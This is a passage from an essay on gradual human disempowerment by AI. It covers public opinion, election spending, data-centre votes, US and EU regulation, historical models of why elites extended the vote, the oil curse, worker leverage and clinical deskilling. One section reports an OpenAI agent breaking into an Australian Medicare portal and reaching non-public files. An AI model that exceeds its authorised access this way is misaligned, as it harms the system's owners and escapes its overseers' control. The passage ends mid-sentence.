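| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
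|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, when AI had not yet disrupted many people's lives. Over the next three years AI became far more capable, but the share of people who were mainly concerned hardly changed. In this series, concern seems to have followed AI's arrival in the news more closely than any harm it did.

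Concern could have increased without changing the answers to this question, because someone who goes from slightly worried to very worried gives the same answer both times. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years did rise, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew also reports that concern among young adults has kept rising.

The June survey also came before several AI incidents became public in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. YouGov draws its samples from people who sign up to take surveys, which can bias the results, so its figures are weaker evidence than Pew's.

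Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that all recruited people at random. The wording affected the results, since many people choose a middle answer when they can, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults in March 2026 and found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup surveyed 3,270 people in May, and only 9% chose the positive answer. In October, 17% of the 2,545 people in an Ipsos survey called AI "extremely bad" for society, and 2% called it "extremely good."

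### What people want governments to do

The poll question closest to gradual disempowerment comes from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. It surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

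However, people could mean different things by human control. One person may be worried about a machine escaping its makers, while another may be worried about gradual disempowerment, such as caseworkers losing the ability to overrule software.

Other polls suggest that many people worry about more dramatic dangers. When Quinnipiac asked in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans worry even more that people will use AI to harm others. It also found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

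In the poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it, and were optimistic about what AI could do for science. AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

If AI becomes a lasting partisan issue, some of the concern among Democrats could fade under a Democratic president. But neither party is clearly more trusted on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

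### How much AI matters to voters

A voter can worry about AI and still choose a candidate because of food prices. None of the figures so far rule that out, because people could call AI a very important priority without ranking it above anything else.

An NBC News exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections comes closer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is high for an issue that barely featured in earlier elections. But voters could name several major factors, and the question combined AI with data centres, so someone concerned only about their electricity bill could have called it a major factor.

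Voters' actions are better evidence of their priorities. They sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported a $1 billion data centre that Meta plans to build there. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centres into its city charter.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had favoured the data-centre build-out, but six weeks before the election, while voters could still punish him, he ordered the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on a moratorium. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

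These are among the few binding limits that public anger about AI has produced. They also affect the industry's basic needs, since AI requires buildings and electricity, and a town can refuse both. But voters were mostly protecting their own communities. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes concerns about electricity costs and local control, and the NBC poll found that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community. A company turned away from Piqua can build elsewhere, and Piqua's benefits office can still replace its staff with software that runs in another state.

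If enough places refuse data centers, computing power could become scarcer and AI could spread more slowly. That would give people more time, but they would still have to work out which jobs or decisions to keep in human hands.

### Money in the midterm elections

The US midterms were an early test of Kulveit and colleagues' worry that AI profits will buy favourable laws. Super PACs spent $79 million of AI money on 68 congressional races, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These groups can spend unlimited sums on US elections but cannot give money directly to candidates.

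The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (about 42%) to support or oppose Bores. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million on the race. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

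By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge takes this as a sign that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. In one race, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

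So far, money has not protected the industry from hostile voters. It could still help the industry where voters pay less attention, such as in committee negotiations over the text of a bill. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, perhaps to gain goodwill from candidates who were going to win anyway.

The safety campaign also depends partly on the industry it hopes to restrain. Sledge reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and that the company gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the non-profit not spend the money on elections. These donations help the people calling for regulation now, but the donors can stop giving.

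### The break-in at an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached files that were not public, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The government learned of the breach only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then announced it and said no personal information was believed to be involved, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

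The Medicare breach did little direct harm, but Prime Minister Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been affected. The government also began a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). In November, the magazine Information Age published a story headlined *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

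This looks like a focusing event, and it suggests that AI does not have to cause a disaster to alarm a government. But it fits Birkland's definition only loosely. Everyone could see the oil from the Exxon Valdez, whereas the Australian public and government knew nothing for about three months, until OpenAI told them. Albanese said this took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra too.

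How competently people could correct the problem therefore depended on a report from the company at fault. A law requiring companies to report incidents within days would help, but it would not reveal whether Australia had lost influence to AI agents it had chosen to use.

### From voluntary pledges to bills in Congress

The US government has also become more cautious. According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), the Trump administration first placed relatively few limits on AI companies, then took a more careful approach in two directives issued in June 2026. One was an executive order inviting companies to show the models most capable of hacking to national security agencies before release. The review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a model, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier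 Models* (2026).

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. These pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

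Congress has been slower to act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three AI bills in the Senate had no timetable for a vote at about the same time, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The proposals have since become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go further, but none of the four is law.

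| Proposal | Form in early December 2026 | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Relies on independent testing bodies and sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with two Democrats and one Republican behind it | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |
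| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Outlaws superintelligent AI and pauses advanced development |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but a Republican president can veto them.

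The government may already have more control over AI companies than the law gives it. Hashim writes that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, companies are paying attention to a government that has no statutory power to stop them. That leverage depends heavily on who is president and what that person wants, whereas a statute would also bind the next administration.

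The bills mostly deal with dangerous models, but a model that meets their safety standards can still replace a ministry's staff. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing people's loss of influence, because it would let the government require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" at AI companies. Hashim thinks this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The requirement would keep people involved in building AI without protecting jobs in the offices that use it.

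### State laws and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws are binding, but they mainly require companies to plan for risks and disclose them.

State AI laws also face opposition from the federal government. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. But that December, President Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls a costly compliance regime "resulting from varying State laws." An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding these laws would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

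Congress seems less interested in overriding state AI laws than it was. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

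The European Union passed a broad, binding law much earlier. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, banned certain uses from February 2025 and placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The rules most relevant to gradual disempowerment cover "high-risk" uses and require human oversight of, for example, systems that help decide who gets public benefits. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies and governments can therefore press for delays even after legislators have passed a law.

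### Two readings of the same years

The response so far offers plenty of support for the view that visible harm leads to correction. In less than two years, the Trump administration went from scrapping its predecessor's AI rules to setting deadlines for safety audits. Three states passed laws, dozens of communities restricted data centres, and industry spending failed to win over voters. Hashim calls the new bills an "immensely positive sign" because a few months earlier politicians had offered only vague statements that something must be done.

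People who expect correctors to fall behind can cite the slow pace of federal legislation. Pew first found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in the summer of 2023, and more than three years later no federal statute lets the government block a dangerous model. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in July 2028, five years after that survey. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups warned Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

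I lean slightly towards the second reading.

Pressure on governments to act on AI has clearly grown in 2026, but nearly all the resulting national measures in the United States are voluntary or unfinished. This delay doesn't necessarily mean that AI has weakened voters or legislators. Congress was deadlocked over oil spill legislation for years before the Exxon Valdez spill, and AI played no part in that.

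The successes are just as hard to interpret. Piqua's voters could remove their mayor because the mayor was elected, and they could obstruct Meta because it wanted to build on land near them. Even on the most pessimistic account of gradual disempowerment, people can push back while others still need their votes, land or work. A real test would require a place where AI already did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue. If officials there could safely ignore a demand for change from a majority as large as the one against data centres, that would support the pessimistic account.

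## Whether workers and voters keep leverage when their labour is not needed

People usually get leverage by withholding something others need. Workers can refuse to work, taxpayers can refuse to pay, and soldiers can refuse to obey. AI could weaken all three kinds of leverage, but probably at different speeds, so people might keep one for years after losing another.

### Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies

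A strike works because it stops output. Suppose a factory makes $1 million in profit a day and its workers demand a one-off payment of $20 million. A 30-day strike would cost the owner $30 million, so it is cheaper to pay. If software and robots kept 80% of the profit coming in, the same strike would cost the owner only $6 million while the strikers lost as much in wages as before, so the owner would do better to wait.

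Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage merely because AI alternatives are available, even if owners don't dismiss anyone.

A tax revolt works by leaving a government short of money. If taxes on wages supply 70% of its revenue and a tenth of workers refuse to pay, it loses 7%. If taxes on AI companies have cut that share to 10%, the same revolt costs it 1%. Many employees could not refuse anyway, because their employers send the tax straight to the government. But states depend on most people paying without resistance, since forcing everyone would be very expensive. They would depend on this less as wage taxes shrank, and the companies paying the new taxes would gain leverage instead.

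Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which human police and soldiers restrain a government. If it treats the groups they come from too badly, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order, such as one to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons that always obeyed would remove the second restraint, and a government with enough of them would have less reason to worry about losing the support of its police and soldiers.

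Surveillance could weaken revolts before robots can replace soldiers. A government that can identify organisers early may need only a few officers to arrest them. But those officers can still refuse, so Mowshowitz would still be right that people keep some influence while armies and police need human recruits.

### Why elites gave people the vote

Voters can remove a government at the next election, so they might not need these threats. But many people first got the vote when they could threaten a revolt. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that this threat was the main reason 19th-century elites let poorer men vote, even though those men would then vote to tax them.

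An elite facing unrest could have paid people to go home, but in this account people know the payments may stop once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote makes a promise of future payments believable because they can then set taxes themselves.

Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority. In any year there is a probability q that the poor could carry out a successful revolt. The elite can respond by paying them for that year or by giving them the vote permanently. If w is a poor person's income and T is the largest payment the elite can make, payments only in dangerous years are worth as much as a steady income of:

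w + T[1 − β(1 − q)]

Here β is how much people value money next year compared with money now.

For example, suppose w is $10,000, T is $5,000 and β is 0.9. A revolt would destroy some wealth but leave each poor person with $13,000 a year. With the vote, each would have $15,000, because the poor would choose the highest workable tax every year.

- If a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, occasional payments are worth $10,950 a year. The poor would rather revolt, so the elite has to give them the vote.
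- If a revolt is possible in eight years out of ten, the payments are worth $14,100. The poor accept them, and the elite keeps power.

The elite switches from extending the vote to relying on payments when q, the chance of a threat in a given period, reaches about 56%. A frequent threat therefore makes the elite less likely to extend the vote, because it will have to keep paying anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state without giving workers real power, while Britain and France extended the vote.

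### The evidence for the threat of revolt

Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that the aim of his electoral reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. In Sweden, the upper classes accepted full democracy in 1918 after an economic crisis and mass protests. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

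The vote also seems to have led to higher taxes and more schooling, as the model predicts. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

Acemoglu and Robinson accept that three other causes probably contributed: elites came to believe in equality, parties were competing for new voters, and the middle class wanted allies. But they point out that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Sweden and Germany became democracies, and that Britain's Conservatives lost the first election after they extended the vote in 1867. Their reading of a few countries' histories is reasonable, but it cannot rule out that elites feared unrest more because they had begun to doubt their right to rule.

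Women's suffrage fits the theory less well, because tens of millions of people got the vote without being able to overthrow the government. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute it mostly to changed attitudes, since the suffragettes' campaign in Britain never seriously threatened a revolution.

### If the threat of revolt fades

AI could change the model by making revolts less likely to succeed. If surveillance and autonomous weapons meant that a revolt would leave people with $9,000 a year instead of $13,000, they would be better off keeping their $10,000. The elite would then offer neither payments nor votes.

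The result is less bleak if AI makes opportunities for revolt rarer but doesn't remove them. When q falls from 80% to 10% in the example, occasional payments are no longer enough, and the elite has to offer something permanent. People who expect to lose the ability to threaten revolt have good reason to demand a lasting right while they still have it.

People in existing democracies already have the vote, and the model assumes that nobody can take it away. Under that assumption, the majority would still set taxes even if the threat disappeared completely. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen, but say it is relatively hard to exclude people once they can vote and have formed parties.

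However, their own account of France shows that people can lose the vote after gaining it. All men got the vote after the 1848 revolution, restrictions took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the next year. If soldiers and workers are part of what deters such moves, AI could weaken that deterrent. The model therefore gives only limited reassurance to people who already vote, because their security depends on one of its assumptions.

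### Governments that live on oil

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Their income usually comes from oil, which takes few workers to produce, so these states offer a partial preview of a government funded by AI profits.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether oil makes governments less democratic. He measured a country's reliance on oil by dividing the value of its fuel exports by its GDP. This gave 46% for Kuwait, 34% for Saudi Arabia and 13% for Norway. Ten of the 15 most reliant countries were in the Middle East, so he also had to check whether the region's religion, culture or colonial history, rather than oil, made its governments less democratic.

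He found that countries that relied more on oil tended to have more authoritarian governments, including outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. That difference fits the concern about AI, because farming employs many people and its income usually goes to private producers.

Ross tested three explanations:

- In the rentier effect, governments keep taxes low and hand out money, so people demand less say over how they rule.
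- In the repression effect, they spend the income on internal security.
- In the modernisation effect, the economy grows without the social and cultural changes that tend to lead to democracy.

A government funded by AI profits could do the first two. The third may apply less, because oil wealth can leave a population with little education, whereas many countries adopting AI already have educated citizens who are used to voting.

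The link between taxes and representation is disputed. Ross cites a study of Jordan that found that pressure for representation grew after foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But he quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes had led people in the Middle East to demand democracy. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but not calls for elections.

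### The dispute over the oil curse

Comparing Saudi Arabia with Sweden can't show what oil did to Saudi Arabia, because the two differ in many other ways. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that studies finding an oil curse had made this kind of mistake. They also suspected that authoritarian government could increase a country's reliance on oil, rather than result from it.

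The study used data from 1800 to 2006 and country fixed effects, which in effect compare each country with itself at other times. If oil blocks democracy, a country should become less democratic than expected as its oil income grows. The study found no evidence of this, according to Andersen and Ross.

Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but there had been a pronounced oil curse since about 1980. Their explanation was that foreign companies had taken most of the profits from oil in developing countries until governments gained control of those profits in the 1970s.

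Researchers have continued to disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on political freedom, using several statistical methods and three measures of freedom.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger depends heavily on who receives the profits from AI. Profits that went to foreign companies would not free a government from needing its own citizens, though it might come to depend on those companies. The danger would be greatest where the government owned the AI or taxed it heavily, which is a problem for proposals to tax AI companies to support displaced workers.

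Much of this research is about whether oil keeps authoritarian countries from becoming democratic, rather than whether new wealth would end an established democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence therefore gives people without the vote more reason to worry than people who already have it, but it is too mixed to support a confident forecast for either group.

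### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the comparison to AI. Oil-rich governments may neglect their people because the people are not the source of their income. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that earn their income from AI to have the same incentive, but stronger. They would gain little from educating people, employing them or supporting them when they were out of work, so they would stop.

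Oil states still employ teachers, soldiers and officials, and a ruler who wanted to diversify the economy would need skilled workers. AI that could do all these jobs would remove this remaining reason to invest in people. Oil income also rises and falls with the price of oil, which sometimes forces governments to tax their citizens.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, a standard pair of examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions prevent the curse. The commenter also thought it implausible that AI would become able to do every job but stop improving before it became dangerous, while several groups controlled systems of about equal power.

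The second objection is about whether such a world would last, but it doesn't remove the incentive, which could matter well before AI can do every job. The first objection is more damaging to the case for a remedy, because if nobody knows why Norway avoided the resource curse, other countries cannot be sure that copying its institutions would protect them.

Incentives also don't determine everything a government does. Many states pay for the care of people who will never work again, because voters want them to and officials think it is right. Drago and Laine's argument is strongest for slow decisions that few people notice, such as whether to keep expanding universities when graduates no longer add much to tax revenue.

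### What redistribution does to leverage

Governments could replace lost wages by taxing AI and giving everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this would only shift the burden onto the state. Their worry is partly about leverage, because the money would flow from the state to its citizens instead of from them to the state.

Suppose a worker pays $15,000 a year in tax and receives $5,000 in benefits. If she left the country, the government would lose $10,000 a year. After automation, she pays no tax and receives $30,000 in benefits, so the government would save $30,000 a year if she left. It could also threaten to cut her benefits if she joined a protest.

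People who lost their wages would have more power with redistribution than without it, since hungry people can rarely keep up a long campaign. But the argument implies that the form of the payment matters. Davidson's idea of giving people capital would help if courts protected it, because the government would then have to confiscate property instead of just cancelling a payment.

The economist Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, prefers to keep people in work by using revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Part of his reasoning is that workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. That leverage would still depend on the work being needed, as patients need care workers, because a strike by people in invented jobs would inconvenience nobody.

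### White-collar jobs

Wages still give most working-age people their income. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that labour's share of US GDP has been around 60% for more than a century. A narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, covering only nonfarm businesses, had fallen to about 54% by 2025. Most of the fall since 2000 came before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot be the main cause.

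In November 2026, the labour-market research group Burning Glass Institute and the non-profit RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from the growth in those jobs between 2005 and 2019. According to Irwin and Brown, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The researchers say that the missing workers were never hired. They caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have contributed. RAISE US has its own ties to the industry. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

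The size of the gap also depends on the trend used for comparison. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, had earlier estimated that office sectors were about 3 million jobs short. He assumed these sectors would keep growing at 1.9% a year, their rate from 2015 to 2019, which were good years for hiring. The later estimate uses a trend that starts in 2005 and so includes the financial crisis.

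Two other findings make it more plausible that AI is part of the explanation. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in core white-collar sectors fell by 1.9% from November 2022 to early 2026, even though their output kept growing. Falling demand alone would normally reduce output too. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

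Slow hiring weakens workers without giving them an obvious moment to resist. A company that dismisses 1,000 people may face a strike. If it instead doesn't replace 1,000 people who retire or resign over five years, nobody loses a job, and the graduates it would have hired can't strike because they don't work there. The remaining staff are also fewer in number and cheaper to replace.

Some influential people already treat mass unemployment as a political danger. Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, told Boak that mass unemployment "could destabilize our country and our democracy." Her group began with more than $500 million for training and other programmes. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites made concessions because they feared unrest. The group's funding resembles those concessions, although donors can later withdraw training money.

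### Two union contracts

Few American workers have a union to bargain with employers over AI. In 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 9.9% of employees as union members, and 5.9% in the private sector. The overall rate was 20.1% in 1983. The decline began long before modern AI, but it means workers face AI with less organised leverage than they once had.

Two unions nevertheless used strikes to limit how employers could replace their members. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023. Its new contract did not ban AI, but it set these terms:

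- Studios cannot treat AI output as a writer's work or use it to reduce a writer's credit.
- They cannot require writers to use AI, though writers may use it if the studio agrees.
- They must tell writers if any material they hand over came from AI.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, represented by the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024. They went back to work after employers offered a raise of about 62% over six years, but the two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025. The contract, which runs until September 2030, bars fully automated equipment and allows other new technology only under rules that protect jobs.

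The dockworkers needed much less time because closing a port holds up imports at once, while studios can keep selling films and programmes they have already made. The dockworkers' terms also do more to preserve leverage, because a port that still needs people to run its cranes will be vulnerable to the next strike.

Both deals expire, and neither binds companies outside it. The writers' contract lasted three years, so the Guild must win its protections again at each renewal, and each time the studios will have better AI. A company that has never hired a Guild writer can release a series made entirely with AI, and if audiences like it, the studios will have less reason to give in to a strike.

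### Votes and rights without work

Nobody needs a job to vote, own property or sue. Pensioners are evidence that people can hold power without working. They cannot strike, yet politicians in many democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. In the 2024 US presidential election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24.

People without jobs can still vote, which is a serious objection to the idea that people matter to governments only while they produce something. A party that offended a quarter of the electorate would lose, whether or not those voters had jobs. If elections remain fair, a population without work could vote itself a large share of the income from AI, much as people in Britain got schools and pensions after they gained the vote.

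Pensioners have the same rights as people who work. A government that tried to take the vote from everyone over 65 would anger their children, many of whom staff its offices and pay its taxes. Pensioners also paid into the system for decades, which makes their claim seem fair to others. No country has yet had most of its adults depend on the state with hardly anyone left whose work protects them, so it is not known what would happen.

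Legal rights have the same weakness. A court order has force because officials carry it out, and a president who ignores one today risks resignations and refusals across the government. If AI did most of those officials' work, whoever instructed the AI would decide whether the order was carried out. Votes and rights will still probably outlast the power to strike, since a government can stop needing workers without anyone repealing the constitution.

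### Scarce workers during the transition

Some workers may gain leverage before they lose it. If a port automates 950 of its 1,000 jobs, the 50 remaining technicians can shut it down as completely as all 1,000 could. Each can also ask for much more, because paying 50 people well costs the port very little.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages first rise as AI takes over more tasks, because people become more productive at the remaining ones. Wages then collapse before automation is complete. Workers would feel most secure shortly before they lost their bargaining power, and governments could take rising pay as a sign that no action was needed.

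Scarce workers also have little reason to bargain for anyone else. The 50 technicians might accept a large raise and ignore the 950 people who had left. Their high pay would give the port a strong incentive to automate their jobs next.

They could do more for others by asking for terms that are hard to reverse. Engineers who maintain a government's AI systems, for example, could refuse to work on a benefits system unless the law guaranteed claimants a human appeal. That would turn temporary leverage into a lasting right, much as the threat of revolt did in the 19th century. It would also require them to risk unusually well-paid jobs for people they had never met.

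## Whether experts and regulators stay competent

A right to a human appeal helps a claimant only if the person hearing the appeal can tell when the software is wrong. Experienced staff can lose that ability through lack of practice, and newcomers may never gain it. Even when plenty of people have the skill, a public body may be unable to hire or keep them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these problems than for others.

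### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence of declining skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics used it only on some days, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

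The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues still found a link between AI and the drop after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences probably remain. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the looking.

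Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may just have been busier. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, he noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, he also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months.

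The detection rate with AI also supports his caution. The Hospitalist reported that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations when using AI, still below the original 28.4%. Trials have usually found that AI raises detection, so either AI helped little in these clinics or something besides lost skill was lowering detection in both groups.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's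 rate differed significantly between the first and last periods.

The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, and they had also gained more than a year of practice by then, which could hide a loss of skill. But Pedersen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. People may look less carefully while they are used to AI help, and recover once they stop using it.

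A temporary loss of skill would be far less serious than a permanent one, though the difference wouldn't help an institution that never switches its AI off. The evidence for deskilling is also very thin, given how often people repeat the claim. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, from Poland.

### Developers who learn with AI

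People cannot recover a skill they never learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a programming library none had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All 52 developers then took a quiz without AI.

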